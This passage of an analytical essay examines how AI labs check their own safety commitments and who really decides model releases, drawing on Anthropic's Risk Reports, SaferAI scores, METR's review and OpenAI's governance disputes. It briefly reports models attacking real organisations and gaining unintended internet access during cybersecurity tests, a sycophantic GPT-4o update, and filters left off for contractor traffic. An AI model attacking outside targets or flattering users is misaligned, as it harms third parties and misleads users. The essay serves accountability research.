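The reviewer then collects evidence. The best evidence is the records people produce as they work, such as scheduler logs, timestamps on test runs, and meeting minutes. Asking the owner whether she kept the promise is quicker, but her answer depends on her memory and confidence. Where a rule applies thousands of times, the reviewer has to sample, and small samples miss rare failures. If 1% of test runs lacked a required step, the reviewer would need to check about 300 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of finding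 at least one failure.

The lab records every missed commitment, however trivial, along with its cause, how long it lasted and who found it. The last detail matters because a lab that learns of its failures from outsiders has a weak review. In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the number of times a model had unintended internet access at 141,006. A scheduled check of even a small sample of transcripts would probably have caught something so common.

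Once a breach is on record, the lab can change its conduct or change the rule. If it does neither, decoupling starts. Changing conduct should be the default, because a rule that changes whenever someone breaks it doesn't restrain anyone. Managers who want to change the rule should be able to explain why they would have wanted the change even if compliance had been easy. Either way, the breach should stay on the record, and any new rule should apply only to conduct after the change.

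### Anthropic's review of its first year

Anthropic's self-review of October 2024 shows how that choice works out in practice. Anthropic listed four shortfalls. The first two were the evaluations that finished three days late and those that lacked basic elicitation techniques. Third, Anthropic had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy, and an ambiguous clause could have required it to amend the policy when it did so. Fourth, in one domain its tests were not designed to establish the policy's "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to keep models from reaching a dangerous capability before the next round of testing.

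Anthropic changed its practice in response to only one of the four issues, by starting to track gaps in elicitation systematically. For the other three, it changed the policy's text by lengthening the interval, clearing up the ambiguity and dropping the fixed buffer. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better.

There is a good case for calling this a correction. Nobody outside the company had noticed the delay, and a company trying to hide a loosening would probably not have listed its own failures beside the new rules. The revised schedule was also still strict by the industry's standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks and gave only Anthropic full marks for how often it promised to test, because Anthropic specified both a time interval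 and an amount of growth in a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for gains in efficiency). Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on this measure.

The argument that Anthropic loosened its commitments rests more on the buffer than on the three days. Frequent tests and a wide buffer both guard against a model gaining a dangerous ability unnoticed. Anthropic doubled the time between tests and dropped the fixed buffer in the same revision. It had an honest reason for dropping the buffer, since it couldn't predict capabilities well enough to say what a sixfold buffer meant. But such poor predictions are a reason to test more often. Anthropic lengthened the interval to allow better tests, so it was trading one protection for another.

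The change to the interval therefore looks like a defensible correction, while the change to the buffer looks like a real loss of protection that Anthropic described openly. A reviewer who only counted breaches would have missed this difference.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Since February 2026, Anthropic has checked itself mainly through its Risk Reports. Each report covers the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The cutoff date for coverage is no more than 30 days before publication. Staff experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it with the internal criticism attached.

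A Risk Report is useful for checking compliance mainly because it reviews what has happened since the previous one. Anthropic has to describe where its safeguards departed from what it last reported, even temporarily, and discuss any Roadmap goals it changed or missed. It must also consider whether decisions it made between reports to start using new models internally still look reasonable. Anthropic can change its practices as long as it tracks and reports noteworthy changes, so this duty is weaker than a promise to keep every safeguard in place.

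GovAI considers the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. But readers can check some of the grades Anthropic gives itself on the Roadmap, because Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the goals' original wording and dates. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) graded three goals, with mixed results.

Anthropic did best on its goal of finding more weaknesses in its own filters than the participants in its bug bounty. It tested its automated system on eight bounty questions against each of three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other, and it took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the bounty. However, the original goal was to outperform the participants collectively, and a group may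 find a wider variety of attacks than its best member does. Anthropic judged that it had met this goal too, but had not yet published the detailed comparison.

Anthropic graded its security moonshots more generously. One project was to simulate the company's work under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September, saying that the staff could do more good on other security work. It then built prototypes, which went beyond the inventory and cost analysis it had promised for that phase. But it said that it "did not focus on" the physical controls, and it marked the goal completed because it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". An outside grader might have agreed, or might have questioned Anthropic's judgment about which components were substantive.

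The third goal concerned Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. By 1 October 2026, the company was to examine a representative sample of training data for conflicts with the Constitution and thoroughly test its methods for detecting misaligned models. On 19 October, it reported that it had tested those methods less extensively than intended and no longer ran the data check routinely. It retired the goal "in its current form". On a scale of met, partly met and missed, the goal would have been partly met.

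Anthropic stopped the data check because it had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and a later rerun found nothing either. Stopping it saved staff time and may have been good management, but several months without a finding are weak evidence of how often the existing reviews will fail, which is when a second check is mainly useful. There had also been trouble with training data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's August Risk Report included a criticism that a mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly.

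### What the August 2026 Risk Report changed

The August report's most serious disclosure was that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors test and rate its models. Anthropic had believed the filters were running. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them poorly.

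Anthropic then used one of its models to search every message the contractors had sent. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The check's weak point is that it covered only a random 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic conceded that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough to misuse the model. Real misuse would therefore have been easiest to hide in those transcripts. If ten of them had been genuine attempts to get help with a weapon, the sample would have had only about a 57% chance of including any of the ten. Reading the other 348 would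 have been little work for a company of Anthropic's size.

The episode is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rules. Since October 2024 the RSP had allowed different safeguards for internal use and sufficiently trusted users, provided that Anthropic relied on access controls and monitoring instead. Here the vetting was weak and the monitoring was off. Nobody had noticed, because the company's first Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A compliance review can only cover the places on its list, so someone also has to check that the list is complete. One way is to list every route by which a person can reach a model and check which safeguards run on each.

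Anthropic revised its published rating of the risk that its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also raised its current estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It said its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low, but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Few companies publish corrections like this, and thezvi thought somewhat better of Anthropic for disclosing so much that it could have kept quiet. Anthropic also concluded from the problems it disclosed that there are more likely to be similar ones it doesn't know about.

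Anthropic also gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether the draft report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, described one section as more reassuring than the full record supported and criticized Anthropic for redacting an informative incident entirely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but said it had lacked the time to address two of them in more detail. A model can read far more internal material than a human reviewer in the same time, but this one is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer because Anthropic trained it and the report partly concerns whether such models can be trusted.

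### Who does the checking

In August the people who wrote the rules, ran the safeguards and assessed the results all worked for the same managers. Banks and other regulated companies try to separate these jobs. The Institute of Internal Auditors describes the usual arrangement in its Three Lines Model. People in the first line do the work and manage its risks. Specialists in the second line set standards, advise the first line and challenge it. Internal auditors, the third line, test whether the other two are doing their jobs. They report to the board so that managers can't hide the findings.

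Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied the model to AI companies in "Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI" (2023). Research and product teams would form the first line, risk specialists the second, and internal auditors the third. He argued that this could close gaps in risk coverage and help directors oversee management. In the case of the missing filters, an engineer in the first line had little reason to think about a setting that worked as designed. But a risk specialist could have kept a list of the routes to each model, and an auditor could have tested a few of them to see whether a dangerous request got through.

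In a later article, "Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function", Schuett also set out the drawbacks. Audits add friction, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the work depends on people who can recognise bad practices. The last problem is especially serious at an AI lab, where the few people who understand a dangerous-capability test well enough to audit it often run it themselves.

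Stelling and colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's policy whether its RSO belonged to the first line or the second. The officer approves decisions about models, which is first-line work, but also oversees how the company carries out the policy and receives reports of breaches. Even so, Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies in their study to describe such an officer in any detail.

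The study, by the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed public comparison of these arrangements. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more weight to the criteria they thought most important. Firm commitments earned more than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

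Some of the weakest scores were for having people who check whether a company keeps its commitments. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, scored 0% for internal audit. The table shows selected scores, including those of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

| Arrangement in the published framework | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Microsoft | Google DeepMind |
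|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Risk governance overall | 49% | 35% | 38% | 25% | 12% |

No company had a complete oversight system. OpenAI scored well for its board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand information and reverse decisions, but its framework didn't provide for an internal auditor to tell the committee what to look for. Anthropic had the officer and an outside compliance review, but no board committee dedicated to risk.

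These scores rate documents rather than conduct, so they can be too low or too high. Amazon and Meta employ internal auditors, and a zero means only that their AI frameworks give those auditors no role. The researchers acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove good conduct either. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework. The study scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's RSP, which predates the rewrite. Still, the gap in governance is harder to excuse than the others, because other industries have had audit departments for decades, while nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risk from a frontier model.

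### Outside reviewers

Anthropic has promised a roughly annual procedural review since at least that version of the RSP, so at least one should have taken place by now. No result appears to be public. The RSP doesn't require Anthropic to publish one, which is a strange omission in a policy that emphasizes transparency so heavily. Anthropic could publish a one-page summary of the commitments tested and the breaches found without revealing any secrets.

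In May, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the substance of that section of the February report. Anthropic had claimed there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

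Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

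METR also worried that contacting only the employees with alarming answers could make the results more reassuring, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field after months of public use. A reviewer who checked only the procedure would have missed these problems, because Anthropic had completed the steps of gathering evidence, seeking feedback and publishing a report.

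Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, which limited METR's independence. METR accepted this because the two were still piloting the process. Anthropic neither used the veto nor redacted anything, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften criticism without being asked. None of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study contained a commitment not to interfere with outside findings. The current RSP is better on this point because reviewers in a full external review must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

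But Anthropic rarely has to commission a full review. The duty applies only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so heavy that outsiders couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The LTBT can also request a review at any time. The Next Web noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report, even though that report corrected the previous one and revealed an eleven-month failure.

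The July 2026 change in access to unredacted reports matters here because objections from employees who have read the full text could lead to an outside review. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic let its technical employees see the redacted passages and asked METR and an internal stress-testing team whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic now guarantees the full text to at least 200 people, while other regular-clearance staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Two hundred readers are plenty if they include sceptics from several teams, but the RSP doesn't specify how to choose them, and they would be a weaker check if managers chose them all from the groups whose work the report describes.

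### Legal duties and newer pledges

Some of these checks now have a basis in law. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to describe the internal governance that ensures they do. The state can seek up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The sum is small for companies of this size, but a public finding that a lab broke its commitments might harm it more.

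The law does not automatically cover a company's best-known promises. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and the RSP leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to separate documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves a similar purpose. A lab could therefore break a voluntary promise without breaking the framework that the state enforces. The checklist should have a column showing whether each promise is legally enforceable, because managers under pressure will be tempted to keep the promises they could be fined for breaking and neglect the others.

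The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a real compliance review. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their adherence to their own frameworks at least once a year, explain any failures and identify corrective measures. They must also assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about severe risks, which closely follows the three lines. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, Meta has refused, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to enforce the underlying duties began in August 2026.

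In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported. To comply, several of them would have to add checks that their published frameworks lacked a year earlier. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The labs have also begun to promise outsiders access from within the company. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside reviewers usually get, and OpenAI has agreements with four evaluation organisations. Many of the terms are still undecided. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent. Access should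 be broad enough for evaluators to examine systems nobody has thought to mention. An evaluator free to test every route to Anthropic's models in 2025 would have discovered the missing filters by sending a single dangerous request through a contractor's account.

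## Who actually decides whether a model is released

An outside evaluator who finds a missing safeguard can only report it, so someone inside the lab has to hold back the model. The person with the formal authority to do that may not be the one who actually decides. For example, a chief executive might sign whatever a trusted deputy recommends, or a safety group without a vote might be able to stop a launch by emailing an objection.

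A person or body has formal authority when a document gives them the right to decide. Whoever effectively controls the decision has real authority, with or without that right. A lab can find out how far the two differ by comparing its documents with its past decisions.

### Comparing documents with practice

The reviewer starts with one type of decision, such as the public release of a new model, because the people who control releases may not control budgets or hiring. She writes down who may propose a release, approve it, delay it and reverse it, and whether anyone may skip a step. The safety framework is rarely enough for this, so she also needs the charters of board committees and any contracts with partners or agreements with regulators, as they stood on the day of each decision.

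Next she looks at past decisions. A lab makes few major releases a year, so she can study all of them, along with a random sample of smaller updates. She should include launches that the lab delayed or abandoned, since safety staff are most likely to have won those disputes. For each decision she records who knew about the plan and when, what information they had, and whose objection changed the outcome. Timing often matters most, because a safety group's approval means little if it receives the test results on Monday for a launch the company has announced for Wednesday. As in a compliance review, calendar entries, dated drafts and messages are better evidence than interviews.

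Finally, she lists where the lab's practice differs from its documents. An approval may be missing or have come after the launch. A committee may have a right it has never used. An investor or cloud supplier with no formal role may have stopped two releases. Some differences make the lab safer than its documents require, for example when a chief executive always defers to the safety team. But that protection depends on one person's habits and can disappear when that person leaves.

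### Why the better-informed person often decides

In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how the person with the right to decide can differ from the person who effectively decides. In their model, a superior has the right to choose among several projects. She and a subordinate each put effort into learning what the projects are worth, but either may fail. If the superior learns this, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. If neither does, they do nothing, because some projects are so bad that choosing at random would be worse.

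The subordinate therefore gets his way when he is informed and his superior isn't. The probability of this, (1 − E)e, is his real authority. With E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, his real authority is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, although he has no formal authority. If the superior pays more attention and E rises to 0.6, it halves to 0.36.

That calculation holds the subordinate's effort fixed, but Aghion and Tirole expect it to fall. His knowledge only affects the choice when his superior is uninformed, so a more attentive superior gives him less reason to investigate. Suppose the burden of his effort rises with the square of e. His best choice of e is then proportional to 1 − E, and it drops from 0.9 to 0.45. His real authority falls to 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18, and the chance that at least one of them understands the options falls from 92% to 78%. On these assumptions, a chief executive who second-guesses every safety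 test could leave the company less informed.

Safety researchers at a lab probably care about being right even when someone overrules them, so this last effect may be small. Other assumptions fit a lab badly in ways that matter more:

- In the model, nothing happens if nobody is informed. At a lab with a launch date and waiting customers, the release may go ahead unless someone stops it, so ignorance favours release.
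- The superior follows her subordinate because their interests overlap enough to make his proposal better than nothing. A chief executive under pressure from investors may not follow a recommendation to wait.
- Only one subordinate makes a proposal. A chief executive hears from a product lead as well as a safety group, and may find the product lead's figures easier to understand.
- The superior knows whether she is informed. A director who has read a reassuring two-page summary may wrongly think that she is.

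Aghion and Tirole's model is still useful because reviewers can use it to examine who has the information as well as who signs. They also argued that overloaded superiors lose real authority to their subordinates. As a lab releases models more often, its chief executive has less time for each one, and whoever writes the recommendation gains influence even though the rules stay the same.

### Release rights on paper

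The table sets out the formal rights in OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's of July 2026 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Right | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give final approval | The chief executive or a designated person | The chief executive and the RSO | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Hold up a release | The SAG can request more testing, but leadership can proceed without it | The RSO, by withholding approval | The same function, by rejecting the safety case |
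| Reverse a decision | The board | No body named, though the board has its ordinary powers over management | No body named |

At OpenAI, the SAG receives a report on each covered model's capabilities and, if the model has crossed a threshold, another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions. The chief executive can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that leadership may decide without the SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule is reasonable, because a group that could block a decision by failing to meet could also delay an urgent safety fix. But it also means that the SAG can affect a decision only if leadership is willing to listen.

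The board's right to reverse a decision is weaker than a right to approve it beforehand, because by the time directors act, customers may depend on the model and someone may already have misused it. The right's value also depends on what directors know. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, the board was to receive documentation without asking for it. The 2025 version gives the board's safety committee (SSC) "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports. This could lower what Aghion and Tirole call E, here the probability that the board is informed, since directors have to suspect a problem before they can ask about it.

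The framework leaves out part of the committee's power. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the SSC would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor. It said the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which cleared the way for OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the framework's thresholds would allow the release.

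Later documents have not replaced the 2025 arrangement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document from May 2026, refers readers to the 2025 appendix for deployment governance. It adds the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which oversees severe risks for the purposes of EU rules. A reviewer should check whether that board receives the evidence before a European launch or only learns what executives in San Francisco have decided.

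At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The October 2024 version of the policy required the two executives to tell both bodies about a decision to proceed before acting on it, so directors and trustees have lost a guaranteed chance to object in advance.

As an exception, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk one lab adds, given the risk that other developers' models already pose. The argument is tempting under commercial pressure because a lab can nearly always point to a competitor with a similar model, so it makes sense to require more signatures. However, Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role,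 and the two executives who would lose sole control of the decision oversee the report in which it would appear. A reviewer could ask each drafter separately whether they would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had no competitors.

The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. Anthropic can release several models between Risk Reports, so many launches depend on the RSO's general duty to approve relevant deployment decisions. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy doesn't require it to tell the board first. The RSO also interprets the policy, which may be the officer's most important power, because a launch that falls outside a rule needs no approval under that rule.

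Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would approve responses to dangerous capabilities. Under the September version, a model that has reached a critical capability level needs an approved safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptably low, before general release. Requiring approval before release is a strength, but outsiders can't tell which council has the final say, who sits on it, or whether Google's executives can overrule it. This lack of clarity helps explain the company's low score for governance in the SaferAI study.

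### The Deployment Safety Board

The best-documented gap between written rules and practice involves the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. In October 2023, OpenAI (2023) told governments preparing for the UK's AI Safety Summit that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". OpenAI described GPT-4 as the first deployment that qualified for review. As described, the board had more authority than the SAG has now, because both companies needed its approval.

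Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, gave the New York Times a different account in June 2024. He said that in 2022, months before GPT-4's release, Microsoft had quietly tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that some OpenAI staff believed contained the model. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the joint board's approval first, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it found out. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he corrected himself and said that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

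Both sides now agree that the tests began without approval. Microsoft could still argue that a small trial is not a deployment, and OpenAI's description of GPT-4 as the first qualifying case fits that view. But the users in India were members of the public, and a company that can avoid review by calling a launch a test has considerable control over what gets reviewed. A reviewer would want to see how the two companies defined "deploy" and whether anyone asked before the trial if it counted as a deployment.

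Other disputes concern what Sam Altman told OpenAI's other leaders about the joint board. Keach Hagey reported in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, that in the winter of 2022 he told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documentation and found that the joint board had approved only one. In 2023, according to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, didn't need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the top lawyer, who didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

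Altman has said he significantly disagrees with Toner's recollection of events, though he was responding to her wider account of his dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and found that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, and the summary does not settle the question of the individual approvals. Much of the evidence against Altman comes from people who wanted him removed, though they could still be right. A dated list of the joint board's approvals would show whether they are, but neither company has published one.

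If Hagey's account is accurate, the directors had formal authority over Altman but relied on him to tell them whether a safeguard had worked. Toner regained some real authority by asking for a document. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses the Turbo problem, because the Safety Advisory Group now decides whether an ambiguous case needs review. But the framework's list of decision-makers does not include the joint board, so anyone trying to determine Microsoft's influence over releases today would have to read the companies' contracts.

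### Warnings that arrived late or changed on the way

An objection can also be weakened before it reaches the person who decides. In April 2023 the New York Times reported that two Google reviewers had recommended blocking the release of Bard, the company's chatbot. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, who ran the reviewers' team, removed the recommendation from their risk assessment and played down the dangers. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed.

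Her last point, about formal authority, may well be correct. But executives could have benefited from knowing that two specialists thought the product was unready, even if the specialists had no vote. A reviewer can easily detect this sort of change by comparing the first draft of a risk assessment with the version that reached the decision-maker.

The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its testing of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date in May 2024. It quoted an employee who said that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be true, because staff might have completed every required test and still had no realistic chance of moving the date.

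OpenAI documented a clearer case a year later. Before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because formal evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The new version flattered users excessively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its published account, the company called the launch the wrong decision and promised to treat such behavioural problems as reasons to block a release. OpenAI had recorded the objection, the reasons for overruling it and the result, which is the information a reviewer needs to judge whether the right people had enough influence.

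These examples come mostly from OpenAI, partly because so many of its employees have talked to reporters. There is no comparable public record of disputed launches at Anthropic. Its decisions may have been better, or its disagreements may have stayed private.

### The Astra pause

OpenAI's handling of Astra, the model it classed as Critical for cybersecurity, is the most recent test of its formal rules. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that reaches this level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level.

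A partial halt followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Many Astra workloads were still on hold, but some training and evaluation continued in environments that met stricter security requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development at the Critical threshold, and called this pause the company's first over safety.

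Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on dates and wording. It did not formally class Astra as Critical until 1 September, so it could argue that the duty to halt had not yet begun. But its governance framework describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out. OpenAI could also argue that its new security requirements counted as the specified safeguards, so work that met them could continue, though the 2025 framework describes safeguards only for the lower, High level. OpenAI also said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, yet Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it in mid-August. An internal standard for Critical models dated before 7 August would support OpenAI's position. If the standard came later, any Astra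 training between 7 August and the standard's adoption would be hard to reconcile with the framework.

It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI's account of 18 August attributes the pauses to "we" and mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC. The SAG might have recommended a complete halt and been overruled, recommended what happened, or heard about it afterwards. Power is clearly allocated only for emergencies during training. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On paper, this gives fairly junior staff more power to stop work than the SAG has over a launch. A reviewer should find out how often staff have used this power and what happens when the research team disagrees with the other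 two.

Release decisions also depend on the staff who supply the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the company did disperse these specialists, the SAG could lose authority in practice while keeping all its formal rights, because it would have less independent information to give the chief executive. Comparing who wrote the capability reports before and after July would help establish whether the team was dispersed.

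By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under the 2025 framework, every covered deployment goes to the SAG, so "may" looks like a weaker requirement. It could also be loose wording for a process that now covers many research decisions the SAG never used to see. The reviews seem to affect releases, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. This shows that someone at OpenAI can stop a valuable product, but a chief executive who does so might be following the SAG's advice or acting without it.

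### Influence that leaves no veto

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether studying decisions in this way measures power properly. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl traced decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and recorded who got proposals adopted and who blocked them. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for decision. Dahl's method would miss the power of a factory owner whom no official dares to propose taxing.

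A reviewer who counted only refusals could mistake an influential safety group for a powerless one. A product manager who expects OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to reject a feature may drop it before the SAG sees it, so a respected group could go years without refusing anything. OpenAI also tells the SAG to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so its influence should show up mainly as conditions on a launch.

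But a group that everyone ignores also records no refusals, and a lab can too easily claim that its safety staff do their best work behind the scenes. The reviewer can check for that work by comparing the first launch plan with the final one and finding out who asked for each change. She can also ask product managers which ideas they gave up and why, and look for messages from the time that support their answers.

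Disagreements in which the company has a lot to lose are the best evidence of who has real authority, even if there are only a few of them. Suppose a lab makes 20 releases in a year and its safety group refuses none. The group and the product lead initially disagree about 12 of them, and in 9 of those the final plan moves towards the safety group's position. If all 9 changes took less than a day's work and the 3 defeats were all requests to postpone a launch, the group has influence only when the company gives up almost nothing, even though it changed most of the disputed plans.

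Outsiders can't yet make this comparison. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the SSC could request delays until OpenAI met certain conditions, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI could keep the discussions private but publish yearly counts of the releases the SAG and the SSC reviewed, the releases they asked to delay or change, and the times the chief executive went ahead against the SAG's advice.

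## Who can appoint and remove the decision-makers

If a chief executive releases a model against his safety group's advice, only the board of directors can overrule or dismiss him. Whether the directors would do so depends partly on who appointed them and who can remove them. It also depends on people without a vote, such as employees who might resign, as OpenAI's directors discovered in November 2023.

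### OpenAI's five days without Altman

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors in the commercial subsidiary. The board had nine members at the start of the year, but three left and the others could not agree on replacements. That left chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

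On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board's three empty seats helped make this possible, because four votes were a majority of six, but a full board of nine would have needed five. Sutskever later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered dismissing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with him.

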